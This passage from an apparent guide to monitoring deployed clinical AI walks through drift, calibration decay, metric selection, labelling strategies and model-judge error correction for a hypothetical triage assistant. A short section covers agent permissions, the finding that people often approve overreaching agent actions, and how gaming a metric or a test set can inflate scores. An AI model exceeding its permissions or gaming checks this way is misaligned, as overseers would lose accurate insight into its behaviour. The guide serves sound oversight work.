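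The pandemic also produced a large shift in the inputs to a model that looked for 14 conditions in chest X-rays. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. A statistical test on the images and the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, but the model's average AUROC stayed roughly level. That average could hide larger changes for individual conditions. In a separate experiment that varied the share of patients from particular hospitals, scores for individual conditions moved more than the averages, which changed by less than 3%.

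More recent field evidence suggests that ranking should not be the first thing to monitor. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. It measured both ranking, using AUROC, and calibration, which is whether the stated risks are right. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them have the event. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a lower slope means that the model's predictions are too extreme.

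| System | AUROC before release | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Slope before release | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: outcomes predicted from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

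Over their first six months, Systems A and B became only slightly worse at ranking patients by risk, but their risk estimates were already inaccurate. A hospital that acts whenever the estimated risk passes a fixed threshold would have acted on the wrong number of patients. Worse calibration was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in patient demographics.

Part of the initial drop may come from the move into live use, as with any new site. The further decline after six months is harder to explain that way, because it happened in the same organisation with the same models. But the study has one author and covers one organisation, doesn't name the systems, and excluded any that staff had retrained or adjusted.

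*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) reports harmful shifts linked to demographics, routes of admission and laboratory tests in data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Updating the model in response improved its performance during the pandemic. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (2026) describes an unmodified model that still ranked later patients well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but had a calibration slope of only 0.58. The paper reports no significant change in the inputs or in how common the outcome was, but with only 152 later patients, a change could easily have been missed.

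### Changes that the system causes

Staff may rely on a system more as they get used to it. When the triage assistant is new, a nurse might skim the unflagged messages and spot 3 of the 5 urgent ones it misses each day. A year later, the same nurse might spot only 1. The assistant still catches 95% of urgent messages, but 4 a day now go unnoticed instead of 2.

Patients can also learn how the tool responds. If 50 people a day discover that the words "chest pain" bring a quick reply and add them to routine requests, false flags could rise from 95 to about 143, and only 40% of flags would be correct. Those words would then be weaker evidence of an emergency, a concept shift caused by the tool itself. Field measurements of growing reliance or learned phrasing are scarce. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists user behaviour as a possible influence on medical AI and asks for observations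 of its effect over time.

A model's inputs can also depend on staff behaviour. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Epic's model did no better than chance when researchers gave it only data recorded before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. The model seems to have picked up signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. If clinicians started waiting for its alert before ordering tests, those signs would appear later and the model would have less information to use.

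Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues formalised the idea in 2020, as *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts. In their framework, D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises when people act on model θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ), not on the data that existed before release. The model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on D(θ).

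A model can fit those data well and still be a bad choice. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be well calibrated on the outcomes it shapes while having the highest possible performative risk. In intensive care, if a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors withdraw treatment as a result, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes such self-fulfilling predictions and the reverse case, in which successful treatment makes the model's prediction look wrong.

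Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 2019 that the better a model and the treatment it prompts are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of deterioration for each of 100 patients, and early treatment halves that risk. Only 20 deteriorate, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital retrains the model on these results, it will predict a 20% risk for similar patients. If staff treat only patients above 30%, they will stop treating this group, and 40 in 100 will deteriorate. Lenert and colleagues recommend including the treatment in the model and caution that retraining is not always the best response.

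The triage assistant would have the same problem if the hospital counted a message as urgent only when the patient later went to an emergency department. If prompt calls from nurses kept 40 of the 95 correctly flagged patients from needing to go, the share of flags counted as correct would fall from 50% to 29%. Clinicians can avoid this by judging each message's urgency from its text, without knowing what happened next.

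### The case for assuming no stability

*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (2026) criticises traditional medical-device regulation for implicitly presuming that a tool still works until something goes wrong. A hospital can instead treat the tool's current performance as unknown until someone has measured it. Anyone who says the tool performs as it did at release then has to provide evidence. A manager can require this evidence even if they think a triage assistant will probably be fine next year.

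Evidence that a system's performance has held up has to rule out a decline large enough to matter. In *RegimeFormer* (2026), which presents a model of proteins, the researchers decided in advance that a fall of 0.05 in the correlation between predictions and experiments would be too much. When they tested the frozen model on later experiments, the correlation changed by −0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.007. The whole interval lay above −0.05, so they could conclude that average performance had held up, though results for individual experiments varied.

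The hospital could set a minimum catch rate of 92%. If clinicians confirm 100 urgent messages and the tool caught 95 of them, the 95% interval is about 89% to 98%, so the true rate could still be below the minimum. If it caught 950 of 1,000, the interval is about 93.5% to 96%, which is entirely above the minimum. Either result applies only to the period and patients it was measured on. For example, the neural network that failed after a good year would have passed a check at six months.

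The staff time and money this monitoring requires are a serious objection to it. If one in every 362 unflagged messages is urgent, a clinician who reads 50 of them a day, at a minute each, will spend 50 minutes a day to find about one missed urgent message a week. Rao and colleagues' NIST report lists resource requirements among the barriers to monitoring, and *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) trades off how often to intervene against operating costs. The evidence needed can vary with the stakes, and an organisation might reasonably decide that a low-risk tool is not worth checking often. It should then say that it does not know the tool's current accuracy, and stop quoting the figure from release.

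Another well-supported objection is that assuming instability will produce needless alarms. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that common measures of input drift correlate only weakly with real losses in performance, and Kore and colleagues' X-ray model kept its average score through a pandemic. Even a real fall in accuracy may not mean the system has got worse, since later cases may be harder, as *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out. These are good reasons not to switch off or retrain a system every time its inputs change. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026) also notes that the support for automated retraining comes largely from retrospective or simulated data. A shift in inputs is a reason to measure performance, and the next step should depend on the result.

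Some systems stay accurate for years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) reports that a model trained on Hong Kong patients from 2008 had an AUROC of 0.85 on patients from 2018, compared with 0.88 for a model trained on patients from 2017. *A Machine Learning Approach for Estimating Person Counts Using Anonymous WiFi Data* (2025) covers only four months, but reports no upward trend in error for models that estimated how many people were in a university library.

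The Hong Kong result is strong evidence against the idea that every model decays quickly, but it concerns ranking, and in Kopanitsa's hospitals calibration worsened first. Establishing the result also took ten years of patient outcomes. A good score at release would not have shown that the model would last. *Drift Happens* (2026), which compares types of neural network on long-term data, finds that the features that most improve accuracy during the training period are the first to lose their value afterwards.

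## Choosing the metrics and the baseline

The hospital can't measure everything about the triage assistant, and the safest way to choose metrics is to start with the harms the system could cause. A team that starts with whatever is already in the logs will probably measure response times thoroughly but fail to measure missed patients at all.

### From harm to metric

Choosing metrics starts with listing the harms the system could cause. The triage assistant could leave an urgent patient waiting in the routine queue, exhaust staff with false flags, serve one group of patients worse than another, or stop working and let messages pile up. Checking the list against NIST's six categories can help find harms that nobody thought of.

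A monitoring plan should name the earliest observable sign of each harm. Suppose a tool labels a patient's urgent message routine. A clinician who read the message the same day could notice the error. Later, the message will have sat unread for hours, and eventually the patient may turn up in an emergency department. Early signs leave time to act, but many are not followed by harm, because a nurse spots the message or the patient recovers anyway.

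The next step is to choose a metric that follows the sign. Overall accuracy is a poor choice here because the triage assistant labels 1,900 of 2,000 messages correctly (95%), and a tool that called every message routine would also score 95%. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a real model for predicting heart failure readmission that had an acceptable AUROC, even though most of the patients it flagged as high-risk were never readmitted. The oversight committee discovered this only because it asked how often a flag was correct, which is what matters to a nurse deciding whether to act on one.

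Each metric then needs a fixed definition that covers the numerator, denominator, time window, data source and subgroups. For the catch rate, the numerator is the urgent messages the tool flagged, and the denominator is all the messages that clinicians judged urgent. The definition must also cover refusals. If the tool refuses to label 10 of the day's 100 urgent messages and flags 86 of the other 90, the catch rate is 86% with the refusals in the denominator and 96% without them. The refusals belong in the denominator because the patients behind those 10 messages are still waiting.

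Finally, a monitoring plan should leave out any metric if no one would act differently when it changed. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a guide for engineers who run large services, applies a similar rule: a signal that appears on no dashboard and sets off no alert is a candidate for removal. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) builds the rule into the plans used at Stanford Health Care, where each metric has a review time, a responsible person and a follow-up action. In *Trust but verify*, a talk on the same work, Keyes (2025) describes monthly reports that estimated how often each language model made claims that the patient's record did not support. GPT-4o mini made such claims far more often than the other models, and the team recommended retiring it.

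A team that drops a metric can still keep the underlying log, within the limits on retaining patient data. Investigators may need the old inputs and outputs to explain an unforeseen fault.

### Metrics that software can read

*Policy Cards* gives an example of a precisely defined metric. For an agent that makes bank payments, it defines the violation rate as the fraction of payment attempts in which the agent's final behaviour broke the declared policy. The target is 0.01 over 30 days, so a bank with 10,000 attempts a month could have 100 violations and still meet it.

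Some violations are too serious to average, so the card lists three that start an immediate review after a single occurrence: a transfer without an identity check, a transfer to a sanctioned party, and an override without approval from two people. Separate detectors flag individual payments, such as those with a risk score of 0.7 or more.

A program checks each card before use. It rejects a card that has no single-event failures, or one with a log retention period shorter than the interval between reviews. It can't check whether the metrics match the harms, so the clinical triage card passes even though its targets don't cover missed urgent patients. That card also sets a limit of 0.1 on "BiasDrift" but doesn't specify which groups or which rate to compare. One engineer might read this as a ten-point gap in catch rates and another as a 10% difference in how often the agent escalates. The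 cards are worked examples, so a hospital should copy their form and set its own numbers.

### What each kind of metric can reveal

Outcome metrics count what happens to people, such as emergency visits after a message the system did not flag. They measure harm most directly, but outcomes take time to appear and have many causes. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, track how often the output of Stanford's tools leads to care. Of the patients whom a tool flagged for hospice and a clinician confirmed, 20% received a referral to inpatient hospice. That figure also depends on families' wishes and available places, so the tool would not necessarily be the cause of a fall.

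Complaints are outcome metrics too, and hospitals often rely on them too heavily. A complaint is a good reason to look at a case, but a lack of complaints is not evidence of good performance, since a patient whose message waited all day may not know that software sorted it. One participant in the NIST workshops expected pop-up surveys to attract only unhappy users, according to Rao and colleagues. At Stanford, however, about 5% of users rated the answers of ChatEHR, a tool for asking a language model about a patient's record, and two-thirds of the ratings were positive. Users also approved 72.6% of the summaries of patients' histories that they rated, but when Shah and colleagues checked 719 summaries against the records, they found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims in each.

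Output metrics describe the system's own work through its catch rate, false flags, refusals and unreadable replies. Software can count refusals and unreadable replies within seconds, but measuring the catch rate requires knowing the correct answers, including for cases the tool did not flag. Clinicians gave positive feedback on 81% of the hospice tool's suggestions, but that figure excludes suitable patients the tool never suggested.

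Input metrics, such as message length or the share of messages from each clinic, are easy to collect and available immediately, but they can't detect a concept shift. They are most useful for finding broken data. Stanford's team periodically re-extracts some test patients' records and compares them with the original copies, which exposes retrieval failures and changes in how staff write notes.

Service metrics show only whether the system is running. Google recommends four: response time, traffic, errors and saturation (how close the service is to its capacity). Averages mislead here too, since 1% of requests can take five seconds even when the average response time is 100 milliseconds. Failed requests should be timed separately because fast failures lower the average.

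Human-use metrics measure what staff do with the output, such as how long they spend reviewing it and how often they overrule it. They can show that nobody is using a tool or that everyone is obeying it, but they are the easiest metrics to misread.

### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

At release, the triage assistant raises 190 flags a day, of which 95 are false. Suppose staff overrule 90 of the false flags and none of the correct ones, giving an override rate of 47%. If the rate is 28% a year later, the tool may have improved, or staff may have stopped reading the flags carefully.

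| Situation | Flags per day | False flags | Overruled | Override rate | False flags among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 190 | 95 | 90 | 47% | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Better tool | 135 | 40 | 38 | 28% | 2 of 97 (2%) |
| Less careful staff | 190 | 95 | 53 | 28% | 42 of 137 (31%) |

A clinician who rereads a random sample of the accepted flags can easily tell 2% from 31%. The sample should also include overruled flags, because dismissing a correct flag is the more dangerous mistake. Tired staff who dismiss flags without reading them can also push up the override rate.

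Hospitals have long experience with software that warns doctors about drug doses and interactions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode these alerts at average rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, so a high override rate might reflect bad alerts or bad decisions. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, which suggests that reviewing a sample of overrides is a usable way to judge whether they were appropriate.

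The override rate also depends on which doctors are working and how ill their patients are. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that in an emergency department, residents overrode 64% of alerts and senior faculty 56%. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least severely ill. A new rota or a quiet month could therefore change the rate even if the software and anyone's care stayed the same. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, which followed a hospital for 18 months, found that the rate changed more among doctors who received more alerts.

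Override counts for each type of case are more informative than the total. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) also recommends recording what the expert chose instead. If nurses keep changing "urgent" to "routine" on requests for repeat prescriptions, the hospital knows which part of the prompt to fix.

### Actions and permissions for agents

An agent's metrics should cover what it did as well as what it wrote: the number of actions of each type, the attempts that the software blocked, the actions that someone had to reverse, and the permissions it used. If an agent has been allowed to delete files for three months and has never needed to, its owner can withdraw the permission. *Policy Cards* logs the rule that allowed each payment, so a reviewer can check an action against the permission behind it. Buyers should ask for such records before choosing a product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026)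 found that 12 of 30 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

Human approval is weak evidence that an action was acceptable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw permission prompts for actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 40.3% of these prompts, and participants who had written their own permission policies approved 66.8%.

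The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grows with experience. An owner should therefore record the fraction of actions that any person reviewed, as well as the fraction approved.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long reviewers take to approve proposals, how often they edit or reject them, and the quality of a sample of reviews. It also describes a direct test of attention, in which testers insert proposals that contain a material error and block the action before it can do damage. A reviewer who approves these proposals is not providing a safeguard, even if they took a long time to do so.

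### Recording the baseline

Hospitals often compare a tool's performance with the wrong figure. A physician interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* described checking later whether overall performance matched what the tool's developers had published. Any mismatch could have been present from the first day of use, as with Epic's sepsis model, rather than developing over time.

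A better baseline comes from live use. For ten days before launch, the triage assistant could label every message while staff work through the queue as usual, without seeing the labels. Their decisions supply most of the ground truth, and a second clinician can check a sample for mistakes. Ten days bring 20,000 messages, about 1,000 of them urgent. If the tool catches 950 of those, the baseline is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 93.5% to 96%. A single day's messages would give an interval too wide to interpret a later result of 91%. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people neglect to record uncertainty. The plan should list the counts and the interval, the dates, the versions of the model and prompt, and the instructions the clinicians followed.

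The silent run is also the last chance to measure how staff perform without the tool. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) recommends comparing people alone, the AI alone and the two together, so that nobody credits the software with gains that came from staff. Override rates and review times can't be measured until launch, and the figures from the first weeks may be untypical because staff are still curious or suspicious.

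The hospital should keep the original baseline on file even after an update gives it a reason to measure a new one. If the team replaced the baseline every quarter and the catch rate fell by one point each time, each comparison would show only a one-point drop, but after a year the tool would be missing 9 urgent messages a day instead of 5.

### When an average hides a failing group

Suppose 10% of urgent messages come from relatives writing on a patient's behalf, and the tool catches only 80% of these. Its overall catch rate can still be 95%, because the rate for everyone else works out at (0.95 − 0.10 × 0.80) / 0.90 = 96.7%. Over the ten-day silent run, the results would be:

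| Who wrote the message | Urgent messages | Caught | Missed | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| Patients themselves | 900 | 870 | 30 | 96.7% | 95% to 98% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% | 93.5% to 96% |

Relatives write a tenth of the urgent messages, but their messages make up two-fifths of the misses, so an urgent message from a relative is six times as likely to be missed as one from anyone else. A single day would have brought only 10 urgent messages from relatives. If the system had caught 8 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would have run from about 49% to 94%, so small groups need longer measurement windows or extra sampling.

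The breakdown also changes what the hospital should do. If relatives send 200 messages a day, about 182 go unflagged, and 2 of those are urgent. That is one in 91, compared with one in 362 across all unflagged messages. Reading all the relatives' unflagged messages would take about three hours a day at a minute each, but it would recover 40% of the misses.

Dolin and colleagues separate two tests: whether performance has dropped below its own baseline by more than an acceptable margin, and whether it is below a fixed minimum. A tool that caught 80% of relatives' urgent messages at release and continues to do so would pass the first test indefinitely. Only a minimum that applies to each group would require someone to address the messages the tool misses.

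The team should choose which groups to check based on the list of harms and what the hospital knows about its patients. Medical Economics' *How patients write portal messages* (2026) reports an analysis of 3.6 million messages, which staff often sort before the doctor sees them. Greetings, length and punctuation helped determine who got a reply from their own physician. After adjustment for other factors, Black patients were 11.6% less likely in relative terms to receive one, with similar gaps by language, education and insurance. These would all be sensible groups to check, and the old process may have treated them unequally before any software was introduced. Dolin and colleagues also describe automated searches for groups in which a model behaves unusually. Searching many small groups will turn up some that look bad by chance, so the team should confirm any finding on new messages before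 acting on it.

### How metrics go wrong

Participants in the NIST workshops raised the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where the data are rather than where the problem is. Even a careful selection process can encourage it. To choose metrics for AI scribes, which draft notes from consultations, the University of California, San Francisco had a panel rate each measure from 1 to 9 for importance and feasibility. Specialists then worked out the sampling and data sources for measures that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. These thresholds keep out trivial measures, but they would also exclude a measure of missed diagnoses that scored 9 for importance and 4 for feasibility. A plan should list such gaps and assign someone to close them.

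The participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If the triage assistant had to meet the 0.9 target for escalation precision in *Policy Cards*, engineers could make it flag only the most obvious cases. With 60 correct flags and 6 false ones a day, its precision would be 91%, but it would miss 40 urgent patients instead of 5. By contrast, Stanford's screen for infections after surgery is meant to miss very little, so its designers expect reviewers to confirm only about 10% of the cases it flags. Tracking the catch rate alongside precision shows when one has improved at the expense of the other. Likewise, a target for the median waiting time needs a second target for the longest waits, since nearly half the patients could wait indefinitely without affecting the median.

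Too many signals can be as bad as too few. Google's Bigtable storage service once sent its engineers so many alerts that many got a routine response or none, and the engineers often missed the problems affecting users. The team switched off the email alerts and temporarily relaxed its target, which gave it time to repair the underlying faults. Google's engineers also avoid relying on someone to watch a screen. A dashboard that suits an engineer may mean little to a ward manager. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* warns that it is hard to make one standard set of metrics suit leaders, clinicians and technical staff, and recommends designing the displays with each group.

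### The triage assistant's metrics

The hospital's list has nine entries, each linked to a decision. The hospital estimates the catch rate from a sample of messages that clinicians label. The next section covers how to estimate it when labels are scarce or late.

| Kind | Metric and definition | Source and window | Baseline | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Catch rate: urgent messages flagged ÷ all messages clinicians judge urgent, counting refusals as misses | Labelled sample, 28 days | 95% (93.5% to 96%) | Whether to return to an earlier version or have staff read everything |
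| Output | Catch rate for relatives' messages, and for each language and age group | Labelled sample with extra messages from small groups, 90 days | Relatives: 80% (71% to 87%) | Whether staff should read all of that group's messages |
| Output | False flags ÷ all flags | Labelled sample of flags, 28 days | 50% (48% to 52%) | Whether to revise the prompt, after checking the catch rate |
| Output | Refusals and unreadable replies ÷ all messages | Software logs, 1 day | 0.1% | Whether to repair the output format or replace the filter |
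| Input | Share of messages by clinic, language and topic | Message records, 7 days | Range over the 8 weeks before launch | Whether to label an extra sample |
| Human use | Flags overruled ÷ flags opened, with the share of false flags among those accepted | Software logs and a reread sample, 28 days | 47% overruled, 5% of accepted flags false | Whether to retrain staff or reduce their load |
| Human use | Time from flag to first reading, median and slowest 5% | Software logs, 7 days | Median 8 minutes, slowest 5% over 25 minutes | Whether to add staff at certain hours |
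| Outcome | Emergency visits within 48 hours of an unflagged message, plus complaints about delay | Hospital records and complaints office, 28 days | Count from the 3 months before launch | Whether to review the cases and label more messages of that type |
| Service | Messages without a label after 5 minutes ÷ all messages | Software logs, 1 hour | 0.2% | Whether to switch to the fallback |

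## Measuring quality when correct answers are late or missing

The triage assistant's most important metric is its catch rate, and the hospital has little of the data needed to calculate it. Staff soon learn which flags were right. But when the tool misses an urgent message, the message goes to the routine queue, and whoever eventually answers it has no reason to record the miss.

### Late answers and missing answers

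Label delay is the time between a system's output and when the ground truth becomes available. A lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults, and a bank confirms a fraud only after the dispute is settled. Problems can grow unnoticed in the meantime. If the triage assistant's catch rate fell from 95% to 90% and the hospital relied on outcomes that took 30 days to arrive, the tool would miss about 150 extra urgent messages before the outcome of the first affected case arrived. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a detector that raised an alarm when precision fell by more than 5%. When labels arrived a week late, the alarms lagged by several steps. When labels arrived a month late, the detector raised no alarms, though the simulation ran for only two steps longer than the delay.

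According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), late labels make an estimate out of date but not biased if neither the delay nor which labels arrive depends on the model's decision or the correct answer. Hospital outcomes rarely meet this condition. The sickest patients reach an emergency department first, so early results contain too many severe cases.

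A more serious problem is selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which correct answers anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a court detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court. At the hospital, suppose staff confirm all 95 correct flags but hear about only one in five misses, through complaints. The apparent catch rate is 95 out of 96, or 99%. If misses double to 10 a day, staff hear about 2, and the apparent rate falls only to 90 out of 92, or 98%.

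Statistical adjustment cannot always correct for selectively missing labels. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail in this setting, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. Reweighting needs some labelled cases of every kind, so if nobody checks unflagged messages, reweighting the flagged ones cannot make up for the missing labels.

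Adding some randomness to the decision solves the problem. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated clinical alerts that fired partly at random and recovered the model's true AUROC by weighting the observed cases. A hospital would be reluctant to withhold alerts at random, but it can get the same benefit by having clinicians read a random sample of the messages the tool didn't flag.

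### Having experts review a sample

Reviewing a random sample of messages requires fewer assumptions than any other remedy. It assumes that the reviewers' answers are right and that every message has a known chance of selection. Reviewers should not see the tool's label, because they may defer to it, and a second clinician should check a share of their decisions. When an outcome will never be observed, expert judgement may be the only evidence available. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients whose treatment decisions hide whether they would have recovered. It uses ordinary metrics where the outcome is certain and experts' estimates, which it acknowledges are imperfect, for the rest.

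Random sampling gives an imprecise estimate when misses are rare. A clinician who reads 50 unflagged messages a day for 28 days will read 1,400 of 50,680 and find about 4 misses. Each sampled message represents about 36, so the estimate is about 145 misses, close to the true 140. But with only about 4 misses found, the 95% interval runs from about 40 to 370. Given 2,660 correct flags over the same period, the catch rate could be from 88% to 99%.

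The hospital can find more misses by sampling doubtful messages more heavily. Suppose a second model marks a tenth of the unflagged messages (181 a day) as doubtful, and these contain 4 of the 5 daily misses. Clinicians still read 50 messages a day but draw more of them from the doubtful group. To estimate the total number of misses, they weight each message by the inverse of its chance of selection. If they read 20 of the 181 doubtful messages, each miss they find there counts as about 9.

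| Doubtful messages read per day | Other unflagged messages read per day | Misses found in 28 days | Standard error of the estimated 140 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (same as a random sample) | 45 | 4 | 71 |
| 20 | 30 | 13 | 50 |
| 40 | 10 | 25 | 71 |

Reading 40 doubtful messages a day finds the most misses, which helps engineers who want examples to fix. But it estimates the total no better than a random sample, because each of the 10 other messages represents 163, so a single chance find adds 163 misses to the estimate. Ignoring these weights would make the estimate even worse, since finding 25 misses in 1,400 messages would suggest about 900 misses in the period instead of 140.

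The method also fails if clinicians stop reading messages that look safe. After the drug warning in the earlier example, the tool would confidently label messages about mild rashes as routine, so few of them would count as doubtful.

Dolin and colleagues describe more elaborate ways to choose cases, such as labelling those on which several models disagree. They also discuss surrogate labels that arrive sooner than the real outcome, such as billing codes, laboratory results, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. A surrogate works only while it remains related to the outcome, and they caution that this relationship can weaken over time. Their position paper is about predictive models. In it, they present the shortage of labels as an open problem and do not test a solution on language models.

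### Running a sentinel set

A sentinel set is a fixed, secret set of test cases that an organisation runs repeatedly through the live system. The hospital could assemble 200 urgent and 200 routine messages, have clinicians agree on the answers, and send the messages through the triage assistant every night. Because the messages and answers stay the same, a change in the results points to a change in the system. The correct answers are already known, so the hospital could learn of a harmful vendor update the next morning.

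The team should compare results message by message as well as in total, because new errors and corrected ones can cancel out. Some labels will change from night to night anyway, so the team should run the set several times at release to learn how many changes are normal.

A sentinel set cannot detect a change in the patients or in medicine. When the new clinic joined, the live catch rate fell to 92%, but the sentinel score would have stayed at 95% because the set contained no messages in the new language. The drug warning cut the live rate to 87%, and the sentinel score would again have stayed at 95% because the set's answers were outdated. Clinicians can relabel the affected messages, but only once someone has noticed the warning.

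The 400 test messages should be kept secret from the engineers, because adjusting the prompt until it passes them will raise the score but may not improve how the model handles other messages. The test messages should also resemble patients' messages, so that the model cannot easily distinguish them, and follow the same route through the vendor's servers.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

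Some methods estimate accuracy from current cases without any new labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers. Each case gets a score s(x), such as the probability of the model's chosen answer. The method then has two steps:

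1. On labelled cases from release, choose a threshold t so that the share of cases with s(x) < t equals the error rate.
2. On current cases, take the share with s(x) < t as the estimated error rate.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates a model's error rate from the share of outputs whose confidence falls below a threshold. The threshold is chosen so that this share matches the error rate measured at release. For example, if a triage assistant labels 5% of messages wrongly at release, and 5% of messages have a confidence below 0.70, the threshold is 0.70. If 8% of messages fall below 0.70 a year later, the estimated error rate is 8%. On a range of image and language benchmarks, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

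Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Even perfect knowledge of the labelled cases at release and of the current inputs determines accuracy only if a further assumption fixes P(y given x), the chance of each correct answer for a given input. The drug warning breaks that assumption. Patients write the same messages about rashes and the tool is as confident as before, so the estimate does not change even though some of the correct answers have. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that a widely used method of this type typically overestimates performance when P(y given x) changes.

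*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes importance weighting, which gives more weight to labelled cases that resemble current ones. This method has the same limit. In the earlier example, medication messages rose from 10% to 20% of traffic, and the tool's error rate on them rose from 14% to 20%. Reweighting the release data gives an estimated overall error rate of 0.20 × 14% + 0.80 × 4% = 6.0%. This is below the true rate of 7.2% because the release data don't include the new errors on medication messages.

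ATC estimates overall accuracy, but the hospital needs the catch rate. In one image-classification test in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), setting a separate threshold for each class roughly halved ATC's error in estimating metrics like the catch rate, from 17.1 points to 8.5. That error is still too large for a hospital that cares about a fall from 95% to 90%. Many vendors' APIs also do not return the probabilities ATC needs. The hospital could use a fall in confidence as a reason to label more messages, but should not report ATC's estimate as a catch rate.

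### Grading with a model judge

A model judge is a language model that grades another system's outputs. It can grade every output within minutes, but it makes mistakes, and the share of outputs that it flags is not the share that are wrong. The two are related by

q = se × p + (1 − sp) × (1 − p)

where

- p is the true share of outputs that are wrong
- q is the share that the judge flags as wrong
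- se is the judge's sensitivity, the share of wrong outputs that it flags
- sp is its specificity, the share of correct outputs that it leaves unflagged.

Solving for p gives a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3% of outputs. The true error rate is then (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%. Out of 10,000 outputs, 128 are wrong. The judge flags 103 of those, along with 197 correct ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are false.

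If the judge's specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.97, the judge flags 296 correct outputs instead of 197, and the share of outputs flagged rises from 3% to 4% even though the system has not changed. An error rate calculated with the old specificity would be 2.6%, twice the true rate.

People have to measure sensitivity and specificity by grading some outputs themselves, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected estimate. In the notation used here, it is

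Var(p) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + p² se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

where n is the number of outputs the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of correct and wrong outputs that people have also graded. With 10,000 outputs, 500 known to be correct and 100 known to be wrong, the estimate of 1.3% has a margin of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be zero. Nearly all of that comes from the uncertainty about specificity. If people had simply graded 600 outputs chosen at random, the margin would have been about 0.9 points.

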